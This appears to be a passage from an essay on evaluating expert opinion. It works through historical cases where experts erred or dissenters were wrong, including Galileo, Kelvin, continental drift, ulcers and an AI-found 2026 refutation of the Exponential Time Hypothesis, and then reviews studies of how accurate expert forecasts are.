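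That may well be true, but the scientific verdict still carries little weight of its own. The eleven were judging a question outside their field, and if they all took their astronomy from one essay, their agreement adds almost nothing to Tycho's argument. They also overstated that argument. Tycho's measurements made the Earth's motion hard to believe, but they fell far short of showing that the idea was foolish.

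On 5 March the Congregation of the Index, which censored books, declared the doctrine false and contrary to Scripture and suspended Copernicus's book until someone corrected it. The Inquisition issued no formal condemnation. In the corrected version of 1620, ten changes turned statements that the Earth moves into hypotheses. Astronomers could still use the system for calculations. Bellarmine also warned Galileo in person not to defend the doctrine, though historians still dispute exactly what he and the other officials ordered.

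Galileo published the *Dialogue* in 1632 with a licence from the censors, and the Inquisition tried him the next year. In the sentence of 22 June 1633, which Famous Trials reprints, the judges found him "vehemently suspected of heresy" for believing that the Sun is at the centre and the Earth moves, and for believing that a person may defend an opinion as probable after the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. They also held that he had broken the order of 1616 and had got his licence by concealing that order.

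The Inquisition made Galileo renounce the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, and it banned the *Dialogue*. It also sentenced him to prison, but immediately changed the sentence to house arrest for life. He had to recite seven psalms once a week for three years. Three of the ten judges didn't sign the sentence.

The second count reveals the most about the trial. The judges wrote in their sentence that an opinion "can in no wise be probable" once the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. Bellarmine had allowed that evidence might one day change how the Church read the Bible, but a scientist can hardly find a proof of a theory if he may not first argue that it is likely. In the same document, the judges repeated the theologians' remark that the doctrine is absurd in philosophy, but they didn't discuss stars, tides or falling bodies.

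### The evidence that settled the question

The argument from the size of the stars was the first to weaken. Jeremiah Horrocks, an English astronomer who died in 1641, had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a cluster of stars, and saw each star vanish instantly. If the brightest were about 5 arcseconds wide, as Riccioli measured, the Moon would have taken roughly ten seconds to cover it. In the early eighteenth century, Edmond Halley called the apparent size of stars an "Optick Fallacy".

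Newton's physics, published in 1687, explained how the Earth could circle the Sun, and by then many astronomers already accepted that it does. Direct evidence came in 1729, when the English astronomer James Bradley announced a different effect from the parallax he had been looking for. Over a year, every star he watched moved in a small loop, reaching about 20 arcseconds from its average position. Bradley explained this by the Earth's motion. A person walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, and similarly an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt the telescope slightly to catch a star's light. The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which gives a tilt of about 20 arcseconds. If the Earth were motionless, there would be no reason for the stars to move like this once a year.

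In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni. The star appeared to shift by about 0.6 arcseconds as the Earth crossed its orbit, about a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. Bessel's measurement showed that Copernicus had been right about the distance of the stars, 295 years after Copernicus published his theory.

In 1757 Pietro Lazzari, a Jesuit who advised the Inquisition, recommended lifting the Church's general ban. He argued that excellent astronomers had rejected Copernicus in 1616 with good reason, but that Newton and Bradley had changed the evidence. The Church dropped the ban the following year.

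### Which kind of case it was

Experts in the 1610s and 1620s were divided over whether the Earth moves, and both sides had serious arguments, so Galileo was not alone against a consensus. Kepler, the emperor's mathematician, had defended the Earth's motion before Galileo did so in public, and the Dutch astronomer Philips Lansbergen defended it in a widely read book in 1629. Copernicans were still a minority, especially at first (historians can name only about fifteen from Tycho's time). A layperson in 1616 who believed Tycho, the most accomplished astronomer of the age, would have been wrong about the Earth without having reasoned badly.

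Officials, not the astronomers who disagreed with Galileo, put him under house arrest. They used practical authority to end an argument that the experts were still having. Their ban also made it harder to learn what Catholic astronomers really thought, since those who agreed with Galileo had good reason to keep quiet.

Galileo's case is poor evidence that experts ignore proofs, because he had no proof that the Earth moves. That proof came nearly a hundred years after his trial, and astronomers accepted it.

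## Other cases in which established experts were wrong

Astronomers disagreed about the Earth's motion in Galileo's day, so his trial is a poor example of experts agreeing on something false. Better examples include Kelvin and other physicists greatly underestimating the Earth's age, most geologists denying that continents move, doctors blaming ulcers on acid and stress, and computer scientists relying for 27 years on a hypothesis that AI refuted in October 2026. In each case, it helps to know why the experts believed what they did, who disagreed, what changed the experts' minds, how long that took, and which of Walton's six questions would have warned an outsider.

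### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Lord Kelvin, the physicist Élisabeth Teissier cited for saying that nobody would ever fly, made a more instructive mistake about the age of the Earth. According to American Scientist (2007), geologists in the early nineteenth century largely accepted that the Earth's age was unlimited. Kelvin thought this broke the laws of thermodynamics, which he had helped develop, because a planet that steadily loses heat can't have been losing it forever.

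He pictured the Earth as a ball of rock that began at about 3,900 °C throughout and has cooled from the surface ever since. The cooled layer thickens with time, like the cold outer layer of a hot turkey in a freezer. If the cold takes 5 minutes to get 1 centimetre into the turkey, it takes 20 minutes to get 2 centimetres in, because twice the depth takes four times as long. As the layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so Kelvin could work out the Earth's age from how steeply it rises today. In modern notation,

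age = (T / G)² / (π × κ)

where T is the starting temperature, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Measurements underground gave a rise of about 36 °C per kilometre, so T / G is about 108,000 metres. With Kelvin's figure for κ, about 37 square metres a year, the age comes to roughly 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he gave a range of 24 to 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

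Kelvin also had a second calculation. The only energy source he could think of for the Sun was gravity, released as its matter fell together, and that would keep it shining for no more than 100 million years. The two results agreed, which must have reassured him, but both were wrong, and for unrelated reasons. (The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about.)

*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, by England, Molnar and Richter, describes geologists' opposition to Kelvin's estimate as virtually unanimous. But the geologists didn't find his error. In 1867 the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he could no more understand the physicists' reasons for limiting time than they could understand the geologists' reasons for not limiting it. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physicists' reasons perfectly if he gave his mind to it.

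In 1894 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth as slowly as through surface rock. If most of the interior were fluid and churning, it would keep bringing heat up to the base of a thin, solid outer layer. If that layer were 50 kilometres thick, the measured temperatures would fit any age for the Earth up to 2 or 3 billion years.

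Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel, so he ruled out a fluid interior. Perry answered with one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets sank through a layer of seemingly solid shoemaker's wax within a year. Rock might likewise be rigid over a day but flow over a billion years. Perry tried to persuade Kelvin in private, failed, and published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. In his reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin disputed that rock conducts heat better when it is hot, and treated this claim as the main basis of Perry's case. But moving rock carries heat upward however well it conducts, so Kelvin did not refute Perry's best argument.

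Most scientists changed their minds about ten years later, and for a bad reason. In 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay gives off heat, and in 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told an audience that included Kelvin that this removed Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. But an American Scientist article shows that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model hardly changes the age it gives. In the model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres or so can reach the surface in 100 million years, and that layer holds about 5% of the radioactive heat. Radioactivity proved decisive later, when geologists used it to date rocks directly.

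Walton's consistency question would have raised doubt, since the geologists disagreed with Kelvin. It would not have led an outsider to the right answer, because the geologists' estimates were as bad as Kelvin's and often worse. The backup evidence question was better, but an outsider would have had to ask what Kelvin's calculation assumed, and it took an engineer, Perry, to see which assumption mattered. Biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted that they couldn't follow his argument. Perry also revered Kelvin, who had turned him from a schoolteacher into a professor within a year, and he didn't press the point.

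### Continental drift

The belief that solid rock can't flow also led geologists to resist the theory of Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, rock formations that continue from one to the other, and fossils such as *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile found only in those two places. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so they couldn't sink into it, just as an iceberg can't sink in water.

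The geologists had some good reasons to doubt Wegener. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak. Wegener also thought measurements showed Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, about a thousand times too fast. The historian Naomi Oreskes argued in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the missing mechanism can't fully explain why geologists rejected drift, because they had accepted the ice ages before anyone knew what caused them. In her view, American geologists also objected to Wegener's method, because they thought he had started with a theory and then looked for facts to fit it.

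Opinion was less uniform elsewhere. Alexander du Toit in South Africa spent years comparing African and South American rocks and defended continental drift. In Britain, Arthur Holmes suggested in the late 1920s that slow currents in hot rock could carry the continents, which is close to the modern explanation. Wegener died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930.

New measurements of the ocean floor changed geologists' minds about Wegener's theory. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records the field's direction as it hardens. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge reasoned that if new ocean floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards, the rock should carry stripes of alternating magnetism that mirror each other on either side of the ridge. Researchers on ships found clear examples of this pattern within three years. By the end of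 the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, more than fifty years after Wegener had proposed it.

American Scientist suggests that geologists might have accepted drift decades earlier if they had understood Perry, because his idea that the Earth's interior flows removed the main physical objection. That is possible, but Holmes proposed a similar idea to geologists who were already arguing about drift, and it didn't persuade most of them. They probably needed the evidence from the sea floor as well.

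A listener who asked Walton's field question in 1926 would have wrongly sided with Wegener's critics, because they were geologists and he was a meteorologist. The consistency question would have worked better if she had asked it in several countries. Geologists in the United States almost all rejected Wegener's theory, but respected geologists in South Africa and parts of Europe supported it.

### Ulcers and the man who drank the bacteria

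Much of the popular story about the discovery that bacteria cause ulcers is true, but the medical profession did not spend decades rejecting the idea. In that story, two unknown Australians made the discovery, doctors laughed at them for decades, and one of the two drank the bacteria to prove the point.

Around 1980, doctors thought that ulcers came from too much stomach acid, which they linked to stress, smoking and heredity. They had evidence that acid played a role, because drugs that reduce it heal ulcers. They also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and a large search of stomach samples in the 1950s had found none. But in 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, began to notice curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, grew the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, after their culture dishes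 sat in the incubator over a long Easter weekend.

An Australian medical society turned down Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting. But *The Lancet* printed letters from both men that year and, in 1984, their study of 100 patients, in which nearly everyone with an ulcer had the bacteria. Other laboratories soon found them too. These findings didn't prove that the bacteria caused the ulcers, since ulcers might have made it easier for the bacteria to settle. Doubt was also reasonable because many people carry the bacteria and most of them never get an ulcer.

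In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, but this didn't settle the question either, because it gave him an inflamed stomach and no ulcer. The stronger evidence came from treatment trials. In one that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. Larger, better-controlled trials had similar results, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacteria. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

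Official advice came twelve years after the first culture, and the necessary trials took up much of that time. Kimball Atwood, an American physician, argued in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that specialists had behaved much as they should, by doubting a surprising claim and testing it. He seems right about the researchers, but ordinary doctors were slower. In the mid-1990s, many American patients were still getting only acid-reducing drugs. The old view was also partly correct, since acid contributes to ulcers, and common painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that bacteria don't.

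In 1982, the backup evidence question would have been the useful one to ask about ulcers. Specialists had good evidence that reducing acid heals ulcers, but little evidence about why the ulcers kept coming back, and hardly any had tested for an infection.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most recent of the four cases comes from theoretical computer science. It concerns a problem about a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of three switches, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The problem, called 3-SAT, is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be rewritten in this form.

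The obvious method is to try every setting, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 30 switches already have more than a billion. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, described a simple shortcut to the interviewer Ryan Peterman. Three switches have eight possible settings, and any one rule about them excludes one of the eight, so a program can try seven cases instead of eight for every three switches. This cuts the billion to at most 282 million (7¹⁰). Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists much better shortcuts that researchers found over the years, from a 1979 method whose running time grows as 1.839ⁿ for n switches to a 2011 method that grows as 1.307ⁿ. But with all of them, each new switch still multiplied the work by some fixed amount.

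In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would always be so. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst cases. A stronger version, SETH, states that as the rules name more switches, the best possible method comes as close as you like to trying every setting. Other researchers used the two hypotheses to prove hundreds of results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem takes at least so long".

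Nobody had a proof of either hypothesis. About two years before the weaker one was disproved, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Lance Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing it. He published them on the blog afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason was that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Williams mentioned another reason to Peterman, which was that SETH is a convenient worldview because it implies that many textbook methods are already the best possible.

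In 2019 Williams published estimates of a 70% chance that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true and a 25% chance that SETH was. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, a conjecture that is still open and implies that 3-SAT has no truly fast method. He thought people were too confident about such matters because surprising new methods turn up all the time, whereas proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everyone expected. Fortnow was more confident, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers couldn't be sure of assumptions like SETH but were unlikely to disprove them soon.

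On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a power of roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n). This power grows a little more slowly than n, so no fixed c can be right. The result also refutes SETH, which implies the weaker hypothesis. A day later Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which its Claude model had discovered and which also has a Lean version.

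Experts changed their minds in about two days. On 28 October, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not checked the proof himself but that the hypothesis was "toast". Two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further simplification a month later. Geologists had needed years of voyages to be sure about the sea floor, but agreement came faster here because a computer-checked proof leaves very little to dispute.

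The dissenters in this case were not persecuted. Williams, a professor at MIT, had said publicly that he didn't believe SETH. Kazuhisa Seto of Hokkaido University didn't believe it either, and he won a Japanese research grant to try to refute it, though he admitted that he had no real grounds for his doubt. OpenAI asked Williams to lead the checking. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before anything was published.

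Most of the earlier research still has value. A theorem that begins "if the hypothesis is true" is still a correct theorem, and Fortnow notes that its conclusion may be true even though the hypothesis is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results survive almost unchanged if researchers start from a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new methods don't refute. OpenAI's method won't make anyone's software faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method tries every setting unless the number of switches and rules reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

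Walton's opinion question, about what the source actually said, would have helped most. Impagliazzo used to remind Williams that he and Paturi had called their idea a hypothesis and not a conjecture because they wanted something at the edge of what anyone understood. A journalist who wrote that computer scientists had shown 3-SAT to need exponential time would have reported a working assumption as a finding. Even a belief that a researcher states can be held partly because it is useful. Williams told Peterman that he found it useful to believe SETH false, because his failed attempts to refute it kept leading him to other results.

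Asking the backup evidence question would have exposed the weak point. A failed search is good evidence that something doesn't exist only if the searchers would probably have found it if it did. A method that beats brute force only on inputs too large for any computer is easy to miss, so the failure to find one was weak evidence that none existed, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

Other assumptions in the field had the same support, and some of them were refuted at about the same time. Researchers believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps, but Anthropic found a method that takes about n¹·⁹⁹⁹². For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the expected n³ steps were reduced to n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵. Gasarch counted three of his favourite assumptions that were refuted within a month and a fourth that was proved true. He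 suggested n¹·⁵ as a new limit for the first task, at least until AI finds a slightly faster method.

### Discoverers and dissenters who were wrong

A list of expert errors leaves out the people who challenged the experts and were wrong. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his university city, Nancy. He detected them by a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen, which observers had to judge by eye in the dark. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect, while many abroad saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenters went on reading off the spectrum as before. As with Benveniste's dilutions, only people who knew what result to expect observed the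 effect.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fleischmann was one of the leading electrochemists of his time, but fusion is a question for nuclear physicists, who pointed out that fusion producing that much heat should have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room. Laboratories at MIT, Caltech and Harwell in Britain tried the experiment and found neither the heat nor the neutrons. By November a panel of the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

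Didier Raoult, a French microbiologist who had published very widely, was working in his own field when he promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 in March 2020. His team's first study had 36 patients and did not assign them to the drug at random. It also left six treated patients out of the analysis, three of whom had gone into intensive care and one of whom had died. Even a reader without medical training could see that leaving them out made the drug look better. In June, RECOVERY, a large randomized British trial, reported that 25.7% of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given only usual care. The journal retracted Raoult's study in 2024.

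Blondlot, Fleischmann and Raoult had better credentials than Marshall did in 1982, so anyone judging by credentials alone would have trusted the wrong men. The way the evidence changed over time was a much better guide. As independent researchers repeated the work with stricter controls, support for *Helicobacter* grew, while support for N-rays, cold fusion and hydroxychloroquine shrank. An outsider who waited a year would have judged all four correctly, or at least leaned towards the right answer. Waiting wouldn't have helped with Perry, because nobody followed up his argument.

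### How often experts are wrong

These cases don't show how often experts err, because people remember them for the errors. In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Fortnow complained about colleagues who doubted that P ≠ NP because the field had been surprised before. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because other people have won it. The colleagues had picked out the surprises and ignored the vast majority of theorems, which turned out as everyone expected. Famous errors are an even more biased sample than these surprises, because a memorable error also needs a hero, a long delay and a clear ending.

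A fairer estimate would start with a set of expert beliefs chosen without knowing how they turned out. Medicine comes closest to having one. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a search for medical reversals, which are cases where a good trial finds that an established practice is no better than a simpler or older alternative, or is worse. They read more than 3,000 randomised trials from *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, picked out those that tested existing practices, and checked whether later reviews had contradicted the results. They found 396 reversals. In one, patients with torn knee cartilage and arthritis did about as well starting with physical therapy as going straight to surgery.

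Many of the 3,000 trials tested new treatments, not established ones, so 396 out of 3,000, or 13%, is not the rate at which doctors are wrong. A better denominator is the number of articles that tested an established practice. An earlier study by Prasad's group found 363 of these in ten years of the *New England Journal*. Of those, 146 reversed the practice, 138 supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

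Even that 40% is not an error rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers seldom spend millions testing a practice that nobody doubts, and leading journals tend to publish surprising results. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 practices, and researchers test the 100 they doubt and find that 40 fail. The failure rate is 40% among the tested practices but only 4% overall if the other 900 are sound. Nobody knows whether they are, so the true rate could be well above 4%. The studies do establish that doctors have held hundreds of beliefs with more confidence than the evidence justified, and that the practices researchers doubt fail often enough to be worth testing.

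The American philosopher Larry Laudan drew a much gloomier lesson from the history of science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he attacked the idea that a theory's success shows it to be roughly true. He listed theories that explained and predicted a good deal but were later abandoned, including phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to give off), caloric (a fluid supposed to be heat) and the ether (the medium physicists thought light travels through). Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose basic entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities we don't. Other philosophers turned this into the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories will probably fail too.

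Laudan chose his examples by hand, so his list has the same defect as a list of famous errors. Most of his examples also concern what the world is made of at a level nobody can observe. Physicists who gave up caloric still believed that heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and most of what the public asks experts about is more like heat flow than like caloric.

Ludwig Fahrbach, a German philosopher, has added that most scientific work has been done since about 1950, while most of the overturned theories are much older. Fortnow made a similar point about his own field in 2018, writing that its major surprises had all come early, with none as large since the early 1990s. Eight years later, three of the field's assumptions were overturned in a month. A long period without major surprises is some evidence that a field has got things right, but weaker evidence once researchers have new methods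 of investigation.

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers proposes that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a plain fact and those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. Examples are the claims that smoking causes cancer and that the Sun is a star. Vickers argues that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned, but he is more cautious about fundamental physics, where several theories may fit the same evidence.

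Three of the four cases fit Vickers's proposal easily. Geologists disputed Kelvin's estimate throughout. The rejection of continental drift, to which Vickers devotes a chapter, was strongest in one country. One of the best-informed people in the field gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis only a 70% chance of being true. Ulcers are harder for him, because before 1982 nearly every specialist in the world would have explained them without mentioning an infection. He could answer that few would have stated as a fact that bacteria play no part, since most had never considered it. But nobody surveyed them, and without a survey it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed consensus was never solid enough to count.

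The standard is more useful for present claims, which people can survey, but few claims will meet it. A doctor's diagnosis of a rash wouldn't, and neither would most forecasts.

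## How accurate expert judgments and technology forecasts have been

Most forecasts don't meet Vickers's standard, so a listener needs another way to decide how far to believe them. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks we should hardly believe them at all, and he thinks the same of expert opinion generally. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) argues that an expert's word is a weak reason to believe a claim unless it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it doesn't. He cites studies in which political experts barely beat chance and experienced doctors predicted elderly patients' wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did. He compares relying on experts to trusting a watch that shows the right time only 55% of the time.

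The watch is more informative than he suggests. A twelve-hour watch can show 720 different times. Suppose it is right to the minute 55% of the time and otherwise shows one of the other 719 times at random. It then shows 3:42 in 55% of cases when the time is 3:42 and in about 0.06% of cases when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of nearly 900. Someone with no idea of the time would go from a 1 in 720 chance of being right to a 55% chance by reading the watch. An accuracy of 55% is nearly worthless only on yes-or-no questions, where the ratio is about 1.2 (55 divided by 45).

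Some of Mizrahi's evidence has the same problem. He reports a 1 in 12 chance that a doctor's diagnosis is wrong enough to cause serious harm. That rate is alarming for patients, but it means 11 in 12 diagnoses have no such error. Picking at random from the hundreds of diseases a patient might have would be far less accurate.

### What the critics of Mizrahi answered

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, points out that experts do more than make risky predictions. A historian may be no better than chance at predicting the next war and still be right about nearly every past war she describes. Seidel adds that the studies Mizrahi cites come mostly from politics, economics, psychology and medicine, where many influences interact, so they provide little evidence about experts in physics or chemistry.

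Seidel also considers a quicker reply, that people who do no better than chance aren't experts. He warns against relying on it, because it would protect experts from any evidence that they perform badly. Hinton, who reviewed the exchange in *Mizrahi and Seidel* (2015), sided with Mizrahi about predictions and with Seidel about expert opinion in general. His position is reasonable but incomplete, because some predictions, such as the dates of eclipses, are among the most reliable things experts say.

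Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, objects that Mizrahi ignores how confidently experts speak. If an economist says that a recession is slightly more likely than not, her listener has good reason to believe that, but no reason to be sure of a recession. Botting would accept an even bet that the time shown by Mizrahi's watch is right. He also notes that experts who do no better than novices may still do better than chance. If amateurs fill in their tax returns about as accurately as accountants do, both may be getting most of them right.

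Mizrahi (2019) replies to Botting in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* that novices can only guess, so an expert who does no better than them is guessing too. This argument fails for tax returns, because nobody fills one in by guessing. His better answer is that Botting confuses how strongly evidence supports a claim with how strongly someone believes it. These are indeed different, but Botting's point can be restated in terms of accuracy. If an economist gives many events a 60% chance, a listener can check whether about 60% of them happen. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and it is a fairer test than asking whether each forecast came true.

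### Political and social forecasts

In the mid-1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates from 284 of them, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government spending more, less, or about the same on defence.

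On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each of three possible answers an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that projected past trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists on a region forecast its future little better than experts on other subjects did. The Institute for Progress also stresses this finding in *Can policymakers trust forecasters*.

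Tetlock also questioned Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings, and they were clearly less accurate than the experts. This is awkward for Mizrahi, because it shows that the experts knew something novices didn't. The students also did worse than the one-in-three guess because they were confident and wrong, so novices don't always perform at the level of chance.

The experts who explained everything with one big idea made less accurate forecasts than those who combined several ideas and doubted them all. Experts who appeared often in the media also tended to be less accurate than those who didn't, perhaps because journalists prefer bold forecasts to hedged ones.

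Many of Tetlock's questions were about events several years away, and people forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid five university groups to compete in forecasting. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the hundreds of questions included the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier rule, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.18 if it happens (0.3² + 0.3²) and 0.98 if it doesn't (0.7² + 0.7²). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

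The winning team, which Tetlock helped lead, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. They stayed well ahead of the other volunteers the following year, which luck can't explain. Few of them were specialists in the subjects they forecast.

Specialists can also do better than uninformed guessing on questions close to their work. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a small tournament about the Covid-19 pandemic in which most of the 17 participants, all public health practitioners in England, scored better than a rational person with no information would have. But those who did well in the first round didn't reliably do well in the second.

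Social scientists have done less well at forecasting broad trends. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports on two tournaments that began in 2020, with 86 teams in the first and 120 in the second. The teams received past data and forecast monthly values for measures such as Americans' life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models, such as the historical mean, or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public.

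Combining 802 guesses cancels many individual errors, so this was a harder test than beating one ordinary person, but researchers who study polarization might still have been expected to pass it. Teams with expertise in the particular subject were more accurate, as were interdisciplinary teams and those that used simple models and past data. Even so, people who are good at explaining why something happened may not be able to predict what will happen next.

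### Experts against formulas

Researchers have compared experts with formulas by giving both the same facts about a case and seeing which predicts the outcome better. A formula might add up points for a prisoner's age, past convictions and employment to predict whether he will reoffend. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

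One reason formulas can be more accurate than experts is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person's answer may change with her mood or the last case she saw. However, people can notice things that no formula includes. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer who knows the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. But people who are free to overrule formulas tend to see exceptions where there are none, and lose accuracy overall.

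Mizrahi concludes from research like this that experts are "much less accurate than decision procedures". Grove's results support a weaker claim, since experts and formulas were about equally accurate in a large share of the studies. Formulas also depend on expertise. In Mizrahi's own example, emergency staff at Cook County Hospital in Chicago recognised heart attacks with 95% accuracy by following a set procedure instead of their own impressions of each case. A cardiologist had devised that procedure using the records of earlier patients, so the staff were still relying on an expert.

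### Experts scored on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke has spent decades testing experts on their own subjects. His method is for decisions that can't wait for better data, such as whether to evacuate people living near a volcano. Each expert on a panel answers the questions the decision depends on, plus about ten or more test questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe 45 such panels with 521 experts, on subjects from nuclear accidents to falls from ladders. They insist that the test questions come from the expert's own field, because scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict how well an expert will do in that field.

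For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers will fall between her low and high figures. For such an expert, the chance that six or fewer out of ten fall within that range is only about 1%. Cooke's score also checks whether the true answers fall above and below her middle figures about equally often.

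Most experts fail this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports on 530 experts in 49 more recent studies. About three quarters of them scored so badly that a well-calibrated expert would score that low less than 5% of the time. The usual fault is giving ranges that are too narrow. In one panel from the earlier collection, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast office rents in Dutch cities. The risk analyst who gave the narrowest ranges of the five was the worst calibrated.

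These failures concern how well experts know the limits of their knowledge. An expert who fails can still be much closer to the truth than a layperson would be, and Cooke's panels contain no laypeople for comparison. The results are therefore a reason not to take an expert's stated margin of error literally, but they don't support Mizrahi's view that an expert's opinion is worth little more than a guess.

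Studies of expert panels show that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences were due to luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts were equally good, the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than those of 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Cooke adds in Resources magazine that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so a listener can't use an expert's reputation in place of a test.

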